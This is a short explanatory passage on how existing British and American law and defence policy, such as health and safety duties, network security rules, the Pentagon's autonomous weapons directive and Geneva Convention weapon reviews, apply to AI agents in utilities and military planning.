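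Britain has no general AI law, but older laws apply. Its 2018 network security regulations require operators of essential services to manage risks to their computer systems, with fines of up to £17 million. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, employers must protect workers and the public as far as is reasonably practicable. A water company that let an agent control chlorine dosing without an independent limit would struggle to argue that it had met this duty, since such limits are cheap and well understood.

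Rules for military AI come mostly from defence ministries. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But it covers weapon systems, and a chatbot that drafts plans isn't obviously one. The British Ministry of Defence's 2024 policy on dependable AI binds the ministry's staff but isn't an act of Parliament.

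Under the law of armed conflict, commanders must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, even when they work from a model's draft. Countries that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, including Britain but not the United States, must also review the legality of any new weapon, means or method of warfare. It isn't settled whether a planning assistant counts as any of these.
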